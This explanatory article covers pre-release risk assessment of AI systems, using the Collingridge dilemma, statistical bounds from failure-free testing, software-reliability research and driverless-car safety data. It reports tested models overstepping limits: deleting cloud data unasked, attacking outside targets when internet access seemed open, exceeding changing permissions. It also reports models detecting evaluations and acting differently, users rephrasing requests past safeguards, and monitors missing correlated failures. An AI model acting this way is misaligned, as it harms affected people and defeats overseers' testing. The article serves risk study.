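# Assessing the Risks of AI Systems Before Large-Scale Use

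## What does it mean to assess an AI system's risk before it is widely used?

Risk assessment means estimating what harm an activity could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. For an established technology, assessors can start from past data, such as the decades of claims that motor insurers hold. A new AI system has little or no such record, but its developer still has to judge its risks before millions of people start using it. An assessment made at that stage is called an ex-ante risk assessment. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have called for such assessments from developers of the most advanced systems, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the rules leave the method largely undefined and that specialists have not agreed on the best one.

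In early September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to decide whether to release a new model called GPT-6 Astra. Two days before the release, the company reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the level defined as "Critical" in the company's safety rules. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and it planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced security functions at first.

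OpenAI also compared Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release. Both models redid the final turn of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had earlier given to an AI agent. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. It flagged nothing at the highest severity level.

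When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it did not know how people outside the company would use the model. Their tasks differ from those of OpenAI's employees (a distribution shift), and OpenAI itself warned against treating the 34 flags as a direct measure of safety outside the company. It also did not know how many capable attackers would try to get past the safeguards, whether software owners would repair their flaws first, or how much damage a successful attack would do. Laboratory tests could not have settled these last questions.

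### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Risk requires a hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a source of possible harm, exposure means the people and things it could reach, and vulnerability means how easily they would be harmed. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) takes these terms from disaster research, where the usual example is a volcano. The eruption is the hazard, the town on the slope is exposed, and the town is vulnerable if it has no shelters or evacuation plan.

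The mix of hazard, exposure and vulnerability differs a great deal between AI systems. With a program that detects skin cancer, the worry is mostly the hazard, since a missed tumour can kill. A system that recommends videos does little damage to any one person but reaches almost everyone online, so the worry is mostly exposure. Zanotti and colleagues' example of vulnerability is the social robot that keeps older people company or helps teach children. Its mistakes are usually mild and few people interact with it, but those people are easier to hurt.

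Likelihood is the probability that a harm occurs over a stated period or number of uses, and severity is how bad the harm is. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two. Analysts often combine them by multiplying. A 1% yearly chance of losing $50 million gives an expected loss of $500,000 a year, and so does a 50% chance of losing $1 million. A firm with $10 million in the bank would survive the $1 million loss but not the $50 million one, which is a good reason to report likelihood and severity separately. In 1981, the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick kept them separate by describing risk in three parts: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that description to AI.

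An ex-post assessment is made after a system has been in use. It draws on deployment data, which record how people use the system, how it behaves and what harm follows. Much of the factual uncertainty is gone by then, but the assessor still has to estimate what would have happened without the system, and people may later find uses that the assessment didn't cover. Zanotti and colleagues, who make this last point, class many AI systems as "experimental technologies", the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's term for technologies whose risks are hard to judge because there is so little experience of operating them.

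OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The technical step was modest, since the company had adapted an existing model for conversation, but a million people were using it within five days. Exposure was the main thing that changed that week, and an assessor who had looked only at the model would have missed it. Some effects may appear only at that scale, which creates the evidence dilemma of whether to act on weak evidence or wait until harm may already have occurred.

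### Five links from system to damage

Five links, each requiring different evidence, connect an AI system to the damage it might do: what the model can do, how it tends to behave, who gets access and how they use it, whether a harmful event follows, and how large the damage is.

Developers can learn most about a model's capabilities, because testing them requires only the model, a task and a way to score the result. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used web browser and another 12 to adapt it to the official version with all its protections. The security company Irregular set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, but none of the 86 involved a fully hardened target. A success under fair conditions proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with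 better instructions, more time or extra tools, so OpenAI treats its capability scores as a lower bound. Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on a test of known browser flaws, but some of those flaws were probably in its training data.

A model that can break into a server may hardly ever try to. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) distinguishes what a model can do from how it is likely to behave in real use. Testers can gather evidence about behaviour before release, but the results can change sharply with the test conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A rate of misbehaviour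 therefore depends on the model's instructions and surroundings as well as the model itself, and the tester has to guess which instructions and surroundings will be common in use.

The model may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that examined Astra for three days, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue that most pre-release tests cover too few situations, do not resemble ordinary use and are recognisable as tests, so they reveal little about how often a model will misbehave. They propose replaying real conversations with the new model, much as OpenAI did with its employees'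 coding tasks.

Access is partly the developer's choice, so it is partly known in advance. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The two forms pose different risks even though the underlying model is the same, and the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers reflects this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must consider a model's propensities (its habits) and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities.

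How people will use their access is harder to know. A developer can consult deployment data from an older model, or run experiments that measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the system than without it. Outsiders have less evidence, but they can use public data. Researchers at OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to predict rates of misbehaviour, and 95% of their predictions fell within a factor of about eleven of the rate in real use. Such predictions are crude, but they are accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-hundred problem from a one-in-a-million problem. None of these methods deals well with people who hide what they are doing.

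The model's capability must then lead to actual harm. An attacker with a capable model must still pick a target and avoid detection, and the target's owner may already have fixed the flaw. Touzet and colleagues therefore insist that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. Harm can also occur without an attacker, and OpenAI also planned for the case in which Astra takes a damaging action that nobody asked for.

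Before release, the evidence on harmful events consists of the baseline risk (how often such events occur without the system), expert judgement and scenarios. A scenario describes a chain of events from a starting condition to an outcome. OpenAI considered three scenarios for malicious use of Astra: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions. For each, it assessed whether Astra reduced the skill, time, money or effort an attacker would need. Estimating the probability of a scenario requires a risk model, which assigns a quantity to every step.

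The size of the damage depends on exposure and vulnerability. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, for example, does less harm if the staff can work from paper. Past losses from similar events can help assessors estimate the damage, as can counts of the people or machines that depend on a given piece of software. Such figures exist for data theft, but assessors have very little data on harms that have no precedent or that build up in tiny amounts across millions of users. Touzet and colleagues found that most published attempts to estimate AI risk go little further than measuring capability, which is at the start of the chain that leads to damage.

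### Three situations of missing data

How much evidence an assessor lacks depends on which models came before. The easiest case is a successor to a widely used model, because the developer has records of real use and can run the old and new models on the same tasks. Comparing the two models is more reliable than relying on either figure alone. If the monitor misses half of all misbehaviour by both Astra and Sol, the true counts are twice the measured ones, but the ratio between them is the same. A successor can still be new in some respect, as Astra was, because OpenAI had no record of what the public does with a model at the Critical level.

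The situation is different when a developer puts a known model to a new use. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and handles recurring work by email, text message and chat. OpenAI repeated many of its earlier tests and added new ones. One new test gave the agent a series of related tasks, and its permissions often changed between tasks without anyone telling it. With five tasks between the first and the last, the agent moderately overstepped its permissions in 8.6% of samples, for example by carrying information from one job into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, the figure was 19.7%. None of the violations was severe. A test that replays a single turn would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because it grows with the length of the work.

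When an AI system has no close predecessor, assessors have to rely on analogy, scenarios and expert opinion. In other fields, engineers have calculated the risk of rare disasters. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 split a nuclear accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues doubt that this method transfers easily to advanced AI. It works where engineers can specify and bound the ways a machine may fail, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose system in an open-ended setting.

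Real systems do not always fit into one of these situations. In 2022, ChatGPT's underlying model had a predecessor, but its use by the general public on that scale was unprecedented. It makes sense to ask the question about each link separately, because a developer may have years of evidence about a model's behaviour and none about who will use it.

### What a probability means

Uncertainty can come from chance or from lack of knowledge. A fair die shows a six one time in six, and studying the die will not improve the forecast of the next roll. If a bent coin has never been tossed, its rate of heads is unknown. A thousand tosses would give a good estimate of that rate, though the result of each further toss would still depend on chance. Similarly, Astra may act differently on two runs of the same task by chance. Its true rate of serious misbehaviour with outside users was unknown on release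 day, but more evidence could narrow the estimate. Touzet and colleagues attribute uncertainty about advanced AI largely to lack of knowledge, because the historical record is short, outside researchers have limited access and it is difficult to interpret how the models work.

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class. Suppose 40 models have been released and a serious security incident followed 4 of the releases, a base rate of 10%. Suppose also that 5 of the 40 models could work unattended, and that incidents followed the release of 3 of those 5. For a new model that can work unattended, using only those 5 as the reference class gives a base rate of 60%. The models in the narrower class are more like the new one, but there are only five of them, and there is no formula for choosing between the two classes.

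The 34 flags in OpenAI's simulation come to 0.063% of tasks, or about one in 1,600. The true rate could be higher, because a sample can contain unusually few flags by chance. The 95% upper confidence bound, which allows for this, is about 0.083%, or one in 1,200. If the true rate were that high, a run of this size would produce 34 or fewer flags only 5% of the time. The bound accounts only for sampling error, so the real rate can be well above it if outside users set different tasks or the monitor misses some misbehaviour.

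Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an assessor gives a 20% probability to each of 50 possible incidents, about 10 should occur; if 25 do, the forecasts were much too low. A single incident is almost no evidence of whether an assessor is well calibrated. Good calibration is also not enough, because an assessor who always gives the base rate may be perfectly calibrated and still unable to tell a dangerous release from a harmless one.

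Finally, a conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if a stated condition holds, while an unconditional forecast averages over the possible conditions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the chance of a serious breach is 10% if a developer opens a model to everyone and 2% if it admits only vetted users, and outsiders think there is a 30% chance of the open release. Their unconditional forecast is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. The developer needs the two conditional forecasts, because the 4.4% includes a guess about its own decision. If it admits only vetted users, nobody will be able to check whether the 10% forecast was right.

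## Why can some effects not be known until a technology is in wide use?

Assessors faced this shortage of evidence long before AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, gave the best-known account of it in *The social control of technology* (1980). Later writers named his argument the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are plain, firms have invested in the technology, other technologies rely on it and people have built habits around it. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment, and wrote that by this stage "control has become costly and slow".

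The premise about early ignorance requires only that early assessors lack the knowledge that would justify control. Someone may correctly suspect a danger in the first year and still fail to persuade anyone to give up the benefits. The argument needs both premises. If assessors could foresee the effects, they could act early, and if change stayed easy, they could wait and correct mistakes as they appeared.

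Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), recount one of Collingridge's examples from the energy industry. Planners err on the high side when forecasting demand because they fear a shortage. They build large power stations to meet the forecast, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as predicted. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. It makes building more large stations look safer than relying on energy efficiency. By the time someone asks whether the growth was necessary, the stations have been built and everyone depends on them.

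### Correcting instead of predicting

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He challenged only its premise about entrenchment, arguing that society should choose technologies it can still correct once they are in use, instead of trying to predict better. He measured this by the control cost, which is the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. He favoured small units, short building times, low fixed costs and keeping several alternatives open.

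Suppose a utility expects a town to need 1,000 megawatts. It can build one large power station for $900 million, or ten small ones, one after another, for $1 billion in total. If the town turns out to need only half as much power, the utility can stop after five small stations, having spent $500 million, whereas the large station would still cost $900 million. The small stations therefore cost $100 million more if the forecast is right and $400 million less if it is wrong, so they are cheaper on average when the chance of error is above 20%. The utility can decide without an accurate forecast of demand, as long as it knows whether such forecasts are wrong more than one time in five. Collingridge would have distrusted even an estimate of that error rate because, according to Genus and Stirling, he thought it deeply misleading to put probabilities on real ignorance.

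Some AI systems are much harder to control after release than others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download. Staged release, which expands access in steps, also limits the harm from a mistake.

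### Do the premises hold?

Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), argue that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power. Collingridge assumes that a technology moves in a line from research to the market, with an early phase and a late one, though he is vague about what "early" and "late" mean. He counts only factual predictions of consequences as knowledge. He also assumes that politicians steer the technology from outside, and leaves out the researchers who shape it from within. Liebert and Schmidt doubt all of these assumptions for modern research, which pursues practical purposes from the start. An assessor can examine those purposes today without predicting anything, though Liebert and Schmidt do not believe that this completely removes the dilemma.

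The assumption about time looks weakest for AI. Developers release models in quick succession, so a new model usually has a predecessor already in wide use. Examining purposes helps less, because a general-purpose model is meant to do almost anything a customer asks.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. It finds that new technologies often cause harm through mechanisms that are already understood. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists know what combustion releases before the engine goes on sale. Most of the regulatory successes involved harms like these. Regulation was slow and contentious when the mechanism of harm was new, as with chlorofluorocarbons, which were already in large-scale use when researchers discovered in the 1970s that they were destroying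 the ozone layer.

Nuclear power was Collingridge's clearest case, and the article counts it as a success. The article puts deaths from the Chernobyl disaster at about 4,000, compared with 13,200 from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone. Assessors could not calculate the risk of a meltdown accurately, but a small number of expert organisations ran the plants, engineers built in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict control. AI falls into the article's most difficult group. The term covers a loose collection of capabilities whose risks depend heavily on how people use them.

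Genus and Stirling object that researchers cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work, which explains why people may fail to correct a technology even when they could. Competitors race to improve the same design and stop looking for alternatives, and experts with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. Collingridge therefore wanted experts to disagree in public and scrutiny to continue after adoption. But he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence. The small, reversible steps he favored are also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which call for large changes quickly.

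Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, share his view that good decisions do not require prediction. Nobody can forecast a particular hurricane far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still reduce the damage. They propose that social scientists work alongside engineers from the start of a research programme to study comparable past technologies, map who is researching what, track public attitudes, and discuss possible futures with researchers and the public. One of their examples is a proposal to clean polluted air by releasing tiny crystals that trap pollutants. Early discussion would reveal that people worry about breathing in the crystals, and the researchers could still change the design.

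Guston and Sarewitz admit that the proposal has practical problems. Nanotechnology was already too large in 2002 for a single assessment to cover, and the public rarely takes an interest before a product is on the market. Small steps also work only if someone monitors the results closely.

Others still favor prediction. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests predicting, as early as possible, the different futures a technology could lead to and which regulations people in those futures would accept. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *A forensics of wishing*, objects to the whole search for a solution because it treats the future as something to design.

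### What hides effects from early assessors

The dilemma describes a problem of timing, but *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) objects that it does not explain why early assessors don't know about some effects. There are several reasons. Sometimes a larger or longer study would reveal the effect before release, and the only obstacle is cost. In other cases, the effect depends on choices or inventions that nobody has made yet, so no study can find it.

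A problem too rare to appear in most tests can occur often once a technology is in wide use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of including a case. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week in early 2026. If each had one conversation a week with this chatbot, it would give dangerous advice about 700 times a week. The developer could find the problem by running millions of test conversations, but that would be expensive.

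Other effects occur only on a large scale. Junior writers replaced by AI at one publisher can look for work at another, but they may find none if every publisher does the same. Bengio and colleagues report no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. A trial with a few firms cannot produce a market-wide loss of jobs. Economists can model it in advance, but they disagree about how large it will be.

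Unexpected uses are harder to study. Models trained to predict protein structures can also predict how proteins interact and help design cyclic peptides, which are ring-shaped chains of amino acids. A list of uses based only on the training task would have missed these. A developer can pay testers to look for new uses, and more testers will find more of them, but the developer can never know that the list is complete. Some uses depend on a discovery that nobody has made. Nobody can foresee these in full, because anyone who could fully describe such a use would already have made the discovery.

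People also adapt to a technology once they have it. When cars use less fuel, people drive more, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that this cancels up to a third of the saving. Users of AI may develop automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without checking it enough. Suppose a model gets 5% of answers wrong and users catch 80% of the errors, so that 1% of answers mislead them. A better model gets only 2% wrong, but its users check less carefully and catch only 30% of the errors. Now 1.4% of answers mislead them, although every test of the model alone shows an improvement. Experimenters could measure this effect by observing people work with the model for several months, so the obstacle is again cost.

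Attackers and defenders deliberately adapt to each other. When a developer blocks harmful requests, some users rephrase them or split them into harmless-looking steps, and the developer has to respond. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability that defenders can use to repair vulnerabilities and attackers can use to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues considered it uncertain which side would benefit more. Testers who play the attacker before release can discover the likely first attacks, but not the later ones, because those will respond to defences that do not exist yet.

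People can often easily foresee what kinds of slow, cumulative effects a technology will have. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* records that during the debate over leaded petrol, which the United States chose as its main fuel in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that conditions would gradually "grow worse". This was difficult to prove. In the 1930s, the official limit for safe exposure came to be based on the work of one dominant scientist, Kehoe, and the limit was wrong. Collingridge used the case to show what happens when a few experts control a field. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes some harms that nobody could have foreseen and others that followed clear warnings.

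AI companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner, may have slow effects too. They have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less social contact. Lonely people may be more likely to start using the apps, so researchers need to follow a comparison group. Studying the effects of five years of use takes five years, so the results will come too late for the release decision, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

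Systems that are harmless alone can do damage together. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a widely used share-trading tool with a vulnerability. Suppose the tool sells whenever the price drops by 2%, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.01%. One copy has no noticeable effect, but a thousand copies selling at once push the price down by 10%, and other firms' trading programs react to the fall. A regulator could simulate a thousand copies of a known tool at some expense. It could not accurately simulate the other programs, because many are secret and some do not exist yet, so it might foresee that a crash is possible but not when or how it would unfold. These chain reactions also make Collingridge's dilemma worse, because once losses spread from firm to firm, late intervention may no longer work, however much is spent on it.

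A forecast can also change the outcome it describes. The forecasts in the hedging circle helped create the demand they predicted, and something similar may be happening with AI. Developers who expect more computing power to yield better models have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, which makes better models more likely. A warning can instead make the predicted outcome less likely. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If no attack follows, it will be hard to tell whether the warning was mistaken or the safeguards prevented an attack.

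In some cases no published forecast can be right, because the forecast changes what people do. Suppose a developer will add safeguards only if the published probability of a serious incident is above 5%, and the safeguards would cut the true probability from 10% to 1%. Any forecast above 5% makes the true probability 1%, and any other forecast leaves it at 10%, so every forecast is wrong, however much the forecaster knows. If the developer instead strengthened its safeguards gradually as the forecast rose, some number in between would be correct. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, 10% without the safeguards and 1% with them.

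### The evidence dilemma and the evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may adopt measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The dilemma is most acute for the risks that scientists understand least. Evidence on harms from AI-generated media is now robust, for example, but researchers studying the risks of future capabilities still rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

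Collingridge worried that technologies would become entrenched. Bengio and colleagues add that an ineffective policy can become entrenched as well, so acting early can also reduce a government's control later. By Collingridge's reasoning, a government acting on limited evidence should prefer rules that it can easily change.

The evaluation gap is the narrower problem that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. Tests often overstate usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. They can understate danger because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and because testers cannot include tasks that nobody has thought of. Companies and governments still base important release decisions partly on such tests. Better tests would narrow the evaluation gap but would help less with the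 evidence dilemma, because even a perfect measurement of a model would not show how employers, attackers and lonely people will respond to it.

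## How much does a test without any failures prove?

A test without any failures sets an upper limit on how often a model fails, but it does not prove that the model never fails, because a test can miss rare failures. Suppose a developer gives a new model 3,000 tasks and the model makes no dangerous mistake.

Call the failure rate p. The model gets through one task without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run has fallen to 5%:

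(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A service used a billion times a day could therefore fail a million times a day and still be consistent with the test results. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 billion tests without a failure. For n tests without a failure, raising the confidence level to 99% raises the bound from 3/n to 4.6/n. A single failure in n tests raises the 95% bound to 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 tests.

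### When the formula does not apply

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but testers often write a small number of tasks and produce more by changing the names and details. If 3,000 tasks are really 100 situations with 30 variants each, and the model handles all the variants of a situation alike, the developer has run only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. Failures also cluster in use, because once somebody posts a wording online that gets past a safeguard, thousands of people can copy it the same day.

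The test tasks must also resemble those in real use and occur in the same proportions. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Engineers had no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Suppose the testers left out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, and the model fails on half of these requests. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, but no number of tests on the other 99% will reveal these failures. Attackers make this worse because they search for inputs that cause failures. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test (evaluation awareness), a problem that older software did not have.

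A test also counts only the failures that graders notice. If graders miss half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, a clean result is no evidence of how often it happens. A wrong medical answer may look fine to a grader who is not a doctor, and no grader could see from one conversation that a companion app is slowly making its user lonelier.

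Finally, the system has to stay the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one. Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat repaired software as a new program and count only the failure-free operation since the last repair. AI developers change their models, instructions and tools so often that few systems would build up a long failure-free record under this rule.

The driverless taxi company Waymo had to fix its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. It finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. A year later the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was installed, though Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

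### One failure in a billion flights

When a failure could kill hundreds of people, showing that a system is safe enough can take an impractical amount of failure-free testing. Aircraft engineers have traditionally required a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to that standard.

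If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it will fail once in about 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, add that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive systems. Even the first failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

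Chatbots can be tested much faster than flight computers. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so a single flight contains hundreds of thousands of chances to fail, and testing usually takes as long as flying. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, which testers could check in a tenth of a second, would need 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard. A chatbot developer can likewise save time by running many test conversations at once. If each conversation costs one cent to run and grade, the 3 million conversations without a failure needed to bound the failure rate at one in a million cost $30,000, and a bound of one in a billion costs $30 million. Large developers can afford that, but they would struggle to write 3 billion realistic conversations and grade them correctly.

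One possible shortcut that Butler and Finelli examined is to repair each fault as testers find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough for a flight computer after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood explains that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them helps less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running.

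The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers can measure the first rate, but inferring the much lower one from it relies on the assumption that the failures are independent.

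The calculation holds only if failures are independent. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s by giving a million inputs to 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than independent versions would have. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes and, as Littlewood notes, some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

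A long test without failures may not reveal that two versions of a system tend to fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in 10 million. Testers who ran the system for a hundred years would probably see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of 1,000. An AI developer who uses one model to monitor another could make the same mistake, especially if both learned from similar data. Multiplying a 1% failure rate by a 1% miss rate gives an undetected failure in one of every 10,000 cases, but if the monitor misses exactly the cases where the first model fails, the true rate is 1%.

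Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding standard or give up trying to demonstrate reliability by experiment. They did not conclude that highly reliable software is impossible. Littlewood also distinguishes achieving reliability from demonstrating it, and points out that some systems have proved extremely reliable in service, though nobody could have shown this beforehand by testing.

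### Predicting the next period

Someone who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failing may mainly want to know whether it will run for another 1,000. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini answered this in 1993 with a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior (the probability of each possible failure rate before the test) and updates it with the results.

Suppose that before the test the assessor has no reason to favour any failure rate over another, and that the system then runs for a time T without failing. A system with failure rate r had a probability of e^(−rT) of achieving this, so high rates are now much less likely than low ones. Its probability of running for a further time t without failing is e^(−rt). Averaging e^(−rt) over all rates, weighted by e^(−rT), gives an overall probability of T/(T + t) that the system will run for this further time without failing.

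A system that has run without failure for some period has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. After 1,000 clean hours, for example, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, which Littlewood uses to illustrate how little a clean record supports. A 90% chance requires a clean record nine times as long as the period ahead. For a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, the record would have to be about 10 billion hours long, which is also the figure Butler and Finelli reached.

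Assessors usually have some evidence before the test, and in the simplest case it works like extra clean hours. If it counts as 9,000 hours and the test adds 1,000 without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is 10,000/11,000, or 91%. For an AI model, the earlier evidence might come from a predecessor in wide use. But assessors have to decide how much of the predecessor's record still applies, and 9,000 hours could count for almost nothing if the new model can do things that the old one could not.

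The prior can also include the possibility that a system never fails in a certain way. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to have no dangerous flaw or to have one that causes a failure in one of every thousand uses, on average. A flawed model has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so if the model passes them all, the probability of a flaw drops from 50% to just under 5%. For an assessor who began at 90%, it would drop to 31%. Both assessors saw the same results and did the same calculation, so they disagree only about the earlier evidence.

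The emergency shutdown software for the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. During the safety assessment, engineers analysed the code and tested it intensively, but the test inputs were not representative of real emergencies. Experts agreed that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000 demands, which was enough once they had re-examined the safety of the whole plant. Demonstrating the original figure with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and researchers later ran a test of that size.

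The station also had a much simpler backup made of fixed wiring, and Littlewood shows how such a backup can justify a stronger claim. Suppose the main software fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault. Even if a faulty backup always failed when the software did, the probability of the whole system failing would be 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million. This assumes that a fault in the backup would not make the main software any more likely to fail, which is easier to believe than that two complicated programs fail independently. An AI developer could try something similar by denying an agent any network connection for work that does not need one, because it is much easier to check that there is no connection than to check everything the agent might do with one.

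### Self-driving cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that driverless cars would have to cover this distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time.

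Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testers can learn about them sooner. At RAND's figure of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives just under 4 million injury-free miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would usually fail either test. It would average three deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 5% chance of none. A fleet ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four.

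Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Crashes with any injury were 82% less common. Waymo's most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

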